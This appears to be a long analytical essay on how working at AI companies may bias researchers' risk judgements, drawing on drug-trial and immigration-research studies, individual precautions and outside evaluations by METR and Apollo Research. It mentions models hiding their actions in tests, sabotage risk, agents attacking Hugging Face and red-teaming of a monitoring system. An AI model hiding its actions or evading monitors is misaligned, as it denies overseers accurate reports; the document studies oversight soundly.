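Industry-funded trials favour the sponsor less often when they also have outside funding, but the reason is unclear. Among the most-cited trials of 2019 to 2022, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Companies might seek partners mainly for their less promising drugs. Academic authorship also doesn't show that academics controlled the study. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.

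In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) removed much of this uncertainty by comparing trials of the same drugs that had different funders. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker was involved. In trials where the maker of paroxetine was involved, 47% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31% on a placebo. In the other trials, 25% improved on the drug and 23% on a placebo.

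Oostrom found that companies do test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, but this design rules out both as explanations for the remaining gap. Differences in dose, length of trial and type of patient explained little of it. Most of it arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. Adding the unpublished trials shrank the gap.

Publication bias misleads doctors who read the journals, even when nobody who ran a trial believes anything false. A researcher writing in ProMarket found signs of a different influence. The bias towards the sponsor was larger for drugs with distinctive side effects, which let the doctors running a trial guess who was taking which drug. Doctors score depression by watching and questioning the patient, so their hopes can affect the score. That is closer than publication bias to distortion in the sense used here. A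 safety researcher makes a similar judgement when she decides whether a model's answer was deceptive, and she usually knows whose model it is.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Drug companies have both money and beliefs at stake, but a study of immigration research comes closer to testing the effect of beliefs alone. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 158 social scientists in 71 teams the same survey data and asked every team whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. Beforehand, they asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

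The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation. Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the results in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) and disagreed. After adjusting for differences such as discipline and statistical skill, they found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. The gap was as large as that between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the estimates.

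They argue that the original analysis missed this because it adjusted for each team's choice of statistical model. If a team's politics affect its choice of model, and the model affects the answer, then comparing only teams with similar models hides the effect of politics.

Five choices mattered most:

- whether to combine attitudes to different social programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly net arrivals
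- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country in the survey
- whether to include the survey from 2016

Together these accounted for 68% of the gap, or 54% when Borjas and Breznau measured the teams' politics differently. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest.

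A researcher could defend any of these choices. But other participants, who reviewed the models without knowing which team had built them or what results they gave, gave higher average scores to the moderate teams than to either of the other groups. People who write AI risk assessments make similar choices, such as which tests to run, how many attempts to allow and whether to average the results or report the worst one. Even if each choice is reasonable, together they can favour one conclusion.

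It is doubtful, though, that politics shifted the immigration results. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but say they depend on how Borjas and Breznau coded the researchers' disciplines. That coding put four teams each in a category of their own, so the analysis had no similar team to compare them with and effectively ignored them. All four contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they were included, the effect was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 models and found a significant effect in only three.

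In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied that there was no coding error and that nothing in the critique required them to change their conclusions. In their original paper, they had run 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88% of them. The two pairs of researchers each tried many models on the same data and came to opposite conclusions, largely because they disagreed about which models were reasonable.

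Borjas and Breznau also used a lenient threshold for statistical significance. They counted results that chance would produce less than 10% of the time, while researchers in many fields require less than 5%. The 10% threshold is common in economics, but *The new rule in economics*, a post on a statistics blog, points out that a table in their reply went up to 20%.

The critics have the better case about the average effect. Before any adjustment, the average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by only 0.033, compared with 0.085 afterwards. Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, so the study couldn't rule out a moderate effect either. The pattern is clearer at the extremes. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. The researchers who ran the study also called the average skew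 small in City Journal and said the extremes stood out.

If the effect is real, money, private information and choice of question can't explain it, because the teams had the same data and the same task. Differences in training might, since political views weren't assigned at random and people who favour immigration may have learned different methods. It also isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would want. A commenter on the blog post said that libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for social programmes.

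Two experiments that Borjas and Breznau describe give firmer evidence about how people judge other people's research. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether they concluded that the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning reviewers gave better marks to the version that favoured the activists. In the other, Norwegian researchers rated a research design more highly when it led to a left-liberal conclusion. The experimenters assigned the conclusions at random, so the conclusions must have affected the ratings. Some of this effect may be sensible, since a surprising result is a reason to look harder for a mistake.

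### Company and university research on AI

Most comparisons in AI cover what researchers study, which is easier to count than what they conclude. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and six American universities. The team used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

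Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. This pattern is consistent with Google's extra review of papers on sensitive topics such as race and gender, but it doesn't show that such reviews caused the difference.

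Strauss and colleagues say that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in actual use. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas they consider high-risk, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Their counts give the following rates, with each paper's count split among its authors' institutions.

| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
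|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The companies published relatively little on misinformation but twice as large a share as the universities on their models' mistakes, although both subjects could embarrass them equally. Without medicine and finance, the totals are about 3.4% for companies and 3.7% for universities. Many universities have hospitals and business schools, so they would probably study those subjects more even if companies had no commercial interests. The remaining gap is too small to support the claim that companies in particular severely neglect these risks, though both groups may neglect them.

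Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology focused on human extinction. Other explanations fit the counts equally well. Companies have unreleased models to test, which universities lack. People who worry about extinction may choose to work at companies. Companies may also study misinformation without publishing the results, since Google DeepMind in particular may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. The comparison can't reveal distortion, because it doesn't examine whether company and university researchers would draw different conclusions from the same test.

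### What a gap in risk estimates would mean

Suppose a survey asked company staff and outside researchers the same question about risk. With invented figures, staff might put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% on average and outside researchers at 13%. The gap could come from selection, from what staff have learned on the job, or from distortion.

A better design would follow people who had all received job offers from the company. Suppose those who accepted gave an average of 9% on the day of the offer, and those who declined 13%. A year later, those who accepted say 5% and the others still say 13%. Four points of that eight-point gap were there before anyone started work, so selection explains them, and the other four appeared afterwards.

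To find out how much of that second part was learning, the company could show some of its confidential evidence to the people who had declined. If their average then fell to 11%, information would account for two of the four points, leaving two unexplained. The staff might have drifted towards their colleagues' views or might know things that no document conveys, or the outsiders might have been too slow to accept good news.

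### Outsiders have their own pressures

In the drug trials, the estimated effect of a maker's involvement depended on the comparison group. When Oostrom compared trials involving a drug's maker with trials that had no industry funding, the drug's apparent advantage was 0.16 standard deviations larger in the trials involving its maker. When all the trials had industry funding, the difference was 0.25. One would expect a larger difference if rival companies also favoured their own drugs, because it would then include the bias of both sides. Someone who took the rivals' trials as the truth would wrongly attribute all of it to the maker.

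Results also differ between funders with nothing to sell. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 registered drug trials, in which outcomes were favourable in 50% of trials with a government sponsor and 62% of those with a non-profit sponsor and no industry contribution. The non-profits may have tested better drugs, or charities that exist to fight a disease may want its treatments to work. It isn't clear which figure is the neutral one.

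Outsiders who assess AI risk also face different pressures from one another. Ruth, the invented adviser, might have a friend called Leah who works at a charity that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Leah's funder gives grants to prevent human extinction, and most of her friends work on the same problem. If she decided that the chance of extinction was 0.1%, she would struggle to explain the purpose of her job. The social pressure could be as mild as friends kindly asking whether she had read the latest essay. Another outsider might work in a university department where colleagues regard talk of extinction as company marketing, and she would lose their respect if she came to believe in the risk. These pressures would raise Leah's estimate and lower the academic's, so the average among outsiders depends on how many of each a survey includes.

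Outside critics disagree about which way the companies are biased. Strauss and colleagues think company researchers spend too much effort on speculative dangers and not enough on harms to present users. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think making superintelligence safe would take many more years of work. If a safety team moved ten people from misinformation to superintelligence, the first group would consider it more biased and the second would consider it less biased.

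Strauss and colleagues also have a mission. They work for the AI Disclosures Project, with money from three foundations, and recommend that companies disclose more data. One of them, Tim O'Reilly, is also affiliated with O'Reilly Media, a publisher, and copyright is among the risks they say companies neglect. These interests are a reason to check the group's explanation as carefully as a company's, but they don't make its counts wrong.

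Insiders and outsiders also influence each other. The company papers in the study had about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the university papers, although the universities had published more than twice as many papers. People move constantly between companies and universities. According to Strauss and colleagues, academics who work with a company often need its approval before they publish. An outsider who agrees with the company may have got her view from its papers. Outsiders influence insiders too, since many company safety researchers come from safety groups outside the companies and keep their friends there. Insiders and outsiders could therefore give the same estimate because they share a bias.

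The direction of each group's errors can be more informative than the gap between the groups' predictions. Suppose staff and outsiders predict how many of 50 new safeguards outside testers will break within six months. The staff predict 10, the outsiders predict 25, and the testers break 15. The staff were too optimistic by 5 and the outsiders too pessimistic by 10. One such result could be chance, but if it happened every time, each group would have good reason to correct its next estimate. They would still have to guess whether the same correction applied to a catastrophe of a kind that has not yet happened.

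## What individual researchers do to protect their judgement

After a year at an AI company, a researcher may not remember accurately what she believed before she joined. Unless she wrote it down, she can't tell how far her views have moved or why. On 3 November 2025, about two weeks before he started at Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith published a long post about how the job might affect him and what he planned to do about it.

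### Joe Carlsmith's preparations

Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team that investigated how much was at stake in AI. Anthropic then hired him to help design the constitution of its AI model, Claude, a document describing the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have.

By then he had published reports on power-seeking AI, scheming AI, and how people might solve the alignment problem. He recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his old team wanted even a reader who distrusted them to be able to follow their reasoning and point out where it went wrong. These reports offer some protection if his views drift without his noticing. If he becomes less worried about AI, he or a critic can go back to the old arguments and check which have failed.

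The record has to be detailed for this to work. In the post, Carlsmith put the probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits. Someone whose estimate had fallen from 60% to 12% could truthfully repeat that sentence. His reports are better for comparison because they set out the argument step by step. Few recruits have years to write such reports, but anyone could write and date two pages in an evening.

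Publishing one's views can also make them harder to give up. People tend to believe what they have argued, and someone known for a warning has a reputation to protect. Carlsmith wrote that he hoped to let his views evolve "without defensiveness or attachment", and refused to promise that they would not move towards those of his new colleagues. He was right to refuse, because keeping such a promise could mean ignoring good evidence. But he could have written down what sort of evidence he expected to change his mind, which would have made a later change easier to judge.

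He also listed his disagreements with his new employer. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, that Anthropic might play an important part in human extinction, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try. He thought he might have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic had. Stating these views in advance reduces the temptation to hide them later, since his colleagues can already read them, and makes it harder for outsiders to treat his taking the job as an endorsement of everything the company does. A recruit with no reputation might risk much more by publishing such a list.

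Carlsmith was worried enough about speech restrictions that he negotiated over them before joining Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish writing specifically about his work there. He may write about anything else, including AI, without approval if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself, and he planned to keep the communications staff informally updated. He still expected social pressure, confidential information and lack of time to cause some friction. If he found he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

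The agreement appears to have left Carlsmith considerable freedom. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he discussed holding back the technology his employer sells, and stated that he was not speaking for Anthropic. He gave the same disclaimer before a March 2026 lecture at Yale Law School, which he posted as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. However, outsiders cannot tell what he decided not to write, and the approval rule also covers his own work at Anthropic, the subject they most need to hear about from him.

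He gave few details of his other precautions, which were to keep in touch with people of varied views and to make sure he could afford to leave. One reader thought anybody in his position should have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of the people they spend most time with. A general intention to stay in touch is easy to neglect in a busy month, but he would at least notice cancelling a monthly dinner with two named critics.

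Carlsmith had heard complaints that Anthropic suffered from groupthink and was overconfident about how far it would put safety ahead of commercial interests. He couldn't assess them from outside, and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he planned to see what he thought "once I actually see the culture up close". No later account has turned up of what he concluded or whether his own views have changed, though he may have given one in his 2026 writing. His case is therefore a good example of what a careful person does before joining, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the precautions work.

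He could use his post for such a review. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked. His reasons were things the company was unusually likely to do, such as sharing demonstrations of frightening behaviour by AI models and advocating the right kinds of regulation and pauses. He was wary of relying on the company to do these things if they would cripple it commercially. After two or three years he could check which of them Anthropic had done and what they had cost the company. If he still thought Anthropic was good for the world but for entirely different reasons, he ought to ask himself why.

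### Savings, friends and rivals

On a forum for effective altruists, one commenter suggested precautions for people who join a frontier company despite the risk to their judgement. The commenter suspected that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their beliefs, and that nearly everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. That can't be true of everyone, because if five colleagues influence only one another, the total influence they exert equals the total they receive.

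One of the commenter's suggestions was that researchers spend far less than they earn and save the rest, so that fear of a lower standard of living doesn't keep them in the job. If a researcher takes home $300,000 a year and spends $100,000, each year's savings cover two years without a salary. If she spends $270,000, they cover about six weeks. Saving more means giving up some comfort, and the plan fails if she buys a larger house after every pay rise.

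Savings may do less to free a researcher than this arithmetic suggests. A former OpenAI researcher recalled fearing that he would make people angry enough to fire him, even when he was roughly indifferent about leaving. If he didn't mind losing the job, more money would probably not have removed the fear. This is only one person's recollection, but it fits the view that social influence is harder to offset than financial influence.

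The same commenter recommended having enough friends outside the company that a researcher wouldn't stay just to keep their social life. Outside friends make leaving less lonely and can also raise arguments that nobody makes at work. Keeping up these friendships takes time, which people in these jobs have little of. The friends may also come from the same AI safety circles as the researcher's colleagues and make many of the same arguments.

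Confidentiality makes these friendships less useful as a check. Suppose a friend tells Ruth, the invented adviser, that her company's monitoring sounds weak. She can't describe the results she has seen, and she thinks, perhaps correctly, that he would agree with her if he had seen them. But she can think this whenever someone outside the company disagrees with her. She could ask him what result would convince him that the monitoring works, then privately check whether the results she has seen meet his standard.

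Zarkesh, the former Anthropic team leader, particularly recommends talking to people at other AI companies. Critics outside the industry might tell an Anthropic employee that her own company is reckless, but staff at OpenAI can show her whether OpenAI is as careless as her colleagues assume. The stay-ahead argument depends on that assumption. According to IT之家, Zarkesh also hoped that Amodei and Altman would spend more time talking to each other.

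The evidence for this advice is mostly Zarkesh's own change of view after hundreds of conversations. An employee with a full-time job might manage a few dozen, and she couldn't discuss the most revealing subjects. Staff at a rival company also have their own reasons to think well of their employer. Zarkesh says the conversations made him much more confident in some of the doubts he had when he left, so they may have partly confirmed what he already suspected.

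An employee could guard against this by writing down what she expects to hear. Before meeting ten people from a rival company, she might predict that two of them would support a joint slowdown even if their company lost its lead. If seven do, she has probably been too cynical about them, although some may be telling her what she wants to hear. If two do, she has little reason to change her mind about the company, however pleasant the people were.

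Contact with outsiders is more likely to last if it helps a researcher do their job. One researcher who moved to Anthropic from Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation, publicly reviewed the decision a year later. They intended to stay but to collaborate more closely with two colleagues from Redwood, because they thought this would help them choose better projects. Collaborators like these can argue about the details of an experiment, which is hard for friends who hear only a vague description. People also learn things by working inside a company, and the same researcher had underestimated how useful Anthropic's internal data would be.

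### Practising disagreement

A researcher who keeps silent about a doubt for long enough may talk herself out of it. Speaking up may therefore protect her beliefs as well as inform other people, and researchers have argued about how to do it.

A Google DeepMind safety researcher said in an online discussion that, when an interview is not purely technical, he says only true things, is careful with the more provocative ones, and avoids subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile. He thought a researcher who repeatedly embarrassed the company would probably stop getting permission to speak to the media. He admitted that someone who took his interviews for his full opinion could get the wrong impression, but thought his influence inside the company justified that risk. He recommended that researchers without a public profile make the same arguments in memos and company-wide chat channels,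 where colleagues would see them.

A critic who wants a worldwide halt replied that researchers should at least mention in passing, in every interview, that they consider the situation crazy and would rather everyone stopped. If a company objected, the researcher should explain how this differs from airing an unrelated political opinion and see whether the company changes its position. If it still forbade the remark, the critic thought the researcher should probably work elsewhere. Testing the limits this way would show researchers what their employer allows, so they wouldn't have to guess, which may make them too cautious.

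The former OpenAI researcher had made that mistake. He described a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, although in hindsight he thought there was often nothing specific to fear. He suggested looking for things to say or do that the company would clearly be wrong to fire someone for. Being fired would then still achieve something, because it would show others how the company behaves.

This exercise carries no risk until someone acts on it, and it can turn a general dread into a list of specific risks. It works less well for a researcher whose visa depends on her job. The DeepMind researcher had another objection. He didn't expect companies to fire people for this, but he worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He may be right, but his prediction is hard to check and would justify silence on almost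 any occasion. A researcher who accepts it could decide in advance which findings would be serious enough to speak up about anyway.

### Looking for the opposing case

Telling oneself to be objective probably achieves little. In bargaining experiments by Babcock and colleagues, warning people about bias didn't help, but the two sides disagreed much less after listing the weaknesses in their own cases. Listing weaknesses gave people a specific task, whereas those who were only warned could assume that the bias affected somebody else.

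A safety researcher could do the same in an hour by writing the best case that a safeguard doesn't work before she signs an assessment that it does. This mainly helps her counter motivated reasoning about evidence she already has. It can't supply arguments she has never heard, so if most of the people who distrust the safeguard work elsewhere, her case will be short, and she may find that reassuring. One of those people could write a better case if the company gave them enough access.

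One experiment with students arguing over a single legal dispute is weak evidence for this habit. A researcher who writes such a list every week might also learn to fill it with objections she can easily answer. But writing the list takes so little time that even a modest benefit would justify it.

### Rules written in advance

The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also proposed that researchers publicly commit to "yellow lines", which would require them to think seriously about changing course if they crossed one, and "red lines", which would require them to change it. In another discussion, someone asked Anthropic's staff to state what evidence would make them leave and how they would learn of it. The second question matters because a researcher may promise to resign over evidence she has no chance of seeing in her job.

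Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, doubts that anyone can draw such lines from test results alone. In an interview, he gave his personal view of when he would stop if he ran an AI company. He would want no part in an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If an AI might be that dangerous but nobody could tell, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, for example whether other companies would follow, and nobody can settle that years in advance.

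A researcher could still decide in advance which of her own findings would make her oppose a release. Suppose that before joining her company, Ruth writes a rule and gives a friend a dated copy: "I will oppose releasing any model that hides what it has done in 1% or more of test tasks." She explains in the document that customers give the company's models about a million such tasks a month and that nobody is likely to notice when a model hides something. A 1% rate would mean about 10,000 unnoticed cases a month, which is the most she would accept.

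A year later, the company tests a new model on 1,000 tasks, and the model hides what it did in 12 of them, or 1.2%. Her colleagues want to release it, and by now she likes them and wants to agree.

She might first say, reasonably, that the result could be bad luck. If the model's true rate were exactly 1%, about 30% of such tests would produce 12 or more cases. She could ask for another 5,000 tasks and agree beforehand to accept the combined result. But if she asked for another 1,000 at a time and stopped as soon as one batch fell below 1%, she would be fooling herself. A model with a true rate of 1.2% would pass each new batch about 24% of the time, and would pass at least one batch out of three more than half the time.

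She might also reread the 12 cases and find that in five of them the model had reported its action in a file the testers overlooked. That would leave seven cases, or 0.7%, which is below her limit. Even if all five corrections are right, her conclusion could still be wrong, because she looked for mistakes only among the results she disliked. Suppose she then checks 200 of the 988 tasks that the testers had passed and finds two in which the model hid something they missed. At that rate, all 988 would include about ten such cases, bringing the total to 17, or 1.7%. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but she can no longer say that careful checking showed the model to be below her limit.

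Her best reason for revising the rule would be that her original assumptions no longer hold. The company now has a monitoring system that catches 90% of hidden actions. If customers still gave the models a million tasks a month, a 1.2% rate would mean 12,000 hidden actions, and the system would miss 1,200 of them. That is far below the 10,000 she was willing to accept, so she could support the release without abandoning anything she had believed. But if use has grown to 20 million tasks a month, the system would miss 24,000 out of 240,000, and she would have to oppose the release for her original reason, even though the monitoring works. If she accounted for the monitoring but forgot about the growth, she would be rationalising, even though each step of her argument would still look sound.

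Ruth can do these checks only because she recorded her reason as well as the number. If she had recorded only the number, she could have dismissed 1% as an arbitrary figure she chose before she understood the job. That may well be true, but she should ask whether she would have called it arbitrary if the model had scored 0.8% and a critic had wanted to block the release.

She could also describe the proposed change to a friend who doesn't know the result, and ask him whether new monitoring and heavier use should make the limit looser or tighter. She wouldn't tell him which answer would allow the release, so he couldn't aim for a particular outcome, though he could still share her biases. She would have to keep the description general enough to protect confidential information.

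Or she might argue that her company should go ahead because a rival is about to release something worse. Her note didn't mention rivals, and they don't affect how often this model hides things. If she finds the argument convincing, she can say that the model is over her limit but that she supports releasing it anyway because of the competition. Her colleagues and managers would then have an accurate account of the danger, and could disagree with her about whether to release the model. If she lowered her estimate of the danger instead, nobody would know she had made a trade-off.

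The consequence Ruth attaches to the rule also matters. When Anthropic's old policy tied certain findings to a pause, Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that the models were below the thresholds. If Ruth had sworn to resign at 1%, her income and her friendships at work would depend on how she classified a handful of ambiguous cases. If she had instead set a yellow line that only obliged her to write down her objection and show it to her friend, she would have less to lose by classifying them honestly. But she could then write the objection, feel she had done her duty, and support the release.

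Nobody seems to have tested whether employees of AI companies keep to rules like these, or whether those who write them judge any better than those who don't. Even if they do, they may have been unusually careful already. A researcher could partly check her own judgement by also recording predictions that will soon be settled, such as how many safeguards outsiders will break by June. If she is too optimistic about her own company's safeguards year after year, she has a reason to distrust her next reassuring estimate, including one she reached by revising a rule.

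## What companies and outside bodies do to limit distortion

Ruth's dated rule works only if she keeps to it. Her company could instead adopt the rule, have a different team apply it, and let outsiders check the result. Frontier companies now do some of this, mostly on terms they wrote themselves.

### Thresholds and challenge teams

A threshold set before testing stops a company from seeing a bad result and then deciding that it is acceptable, but people can still argue about which side of the threshold the result falls on. According to the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor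 of 2 overall". METR, the non-profit evaluator, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), there would be a 46% chance that the true value was above the threshold of two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. A company could avoid this kind of argument by deciding in advance not only the threshold but also how sure it has to be that the threshold hasn't been crossed. If it treated the threshold as crossed unless it was 90% sure otherwise, it would need an estimate of about 1.6 or lower, given the same standard error, to conclude that it was below the threshold.

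Companies also assign people to attack their safety claims. Since January 2024 Anthropic has had an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. Outsiders have done similar work for short periods. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

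If an attacker gets a forbidden action past the monitor, the result is hard to explain away because it is unambiguous and her colleagues can repeat the attack. A challenge team has less to work with when the safety case depends on a judgement, such as how often a future model will try to deceive its users. The team can then only offer arguments, and colleagues may not take them seriously if they think the team is objecting only because that is its job.

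In a laboratory study, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared sincere dissenters with people asked to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up more support for what they already believed.

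An appointed critic may still be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups enjoyed the work more. Participants in both studies had little at stake. The results suggest that a company should fill its challenge team with people who actually doubt the safety case, and replace members who stop doubting it. A genuine doubter may also make it easier for others to speak, as the dissenting partner did in Asch's experiments.

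An anonymous poll could show whether a company has any such people left, but the answers are useful only if the questions are good. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey of its staff's use of AI, and METR (2026) thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size and the framing and coarseness of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

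### Outside reviews of risk reports

METR's early work with AI companies gave the public little protection. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that people should not consider GPT-4 or Claude to have passed a METR audit. METR did the work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it had found.

METR has more freedom now. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the company. METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted version and thought that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

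The next review was more critical. METR judged in May that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR had seen evidence that the public had not, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

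In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August report, which contained the disputed factor of two. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

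This review also revealed a gap between Anthropic's private and public accounts that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. Anthropic's authors had written privately that they might be above a factor of two, but the public version left this out. Workplace pressure had therefore not stopped them from recognising the possibility. Although a summary has to simplify, the omission favoured the company.

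On the same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took about 11 weeks and included interviews with employees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's team did not entirely agree about the result.

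In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of what they found most informative, although they could freely publish their broadest conclusions. They included a table showing which important evidence they could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

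Both reasons may be true, and the second is a version of the stay-ahead argument. Readers can't tell how much each contributed. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR has less reason to want a particular answer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers can run out of time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the three outside investigators had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, because the investigators had so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

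On 12 September, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. During negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

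Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal, for example between METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
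| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records that bear on agreed questions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can make narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

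The METR column draws on NDTV's article and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Apollo Research's task is to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo regards as essential its right to explain publicly what it could not examine. But it can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and argues that the pilot is welcome but falls short of Altman's pledge.

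Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

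The approved list could hide the doubts an evaluator needs to hear. If Ruth's company let an outsider interview three of her four colleagues, all three would say 2%. Ruth could ask to join the list, but her managers would then know that she had something to say.

In October OpenAI gave its staff another reason to hesitate when it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, employees who believe Balesni will be more careful about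 what they tell Apollo.

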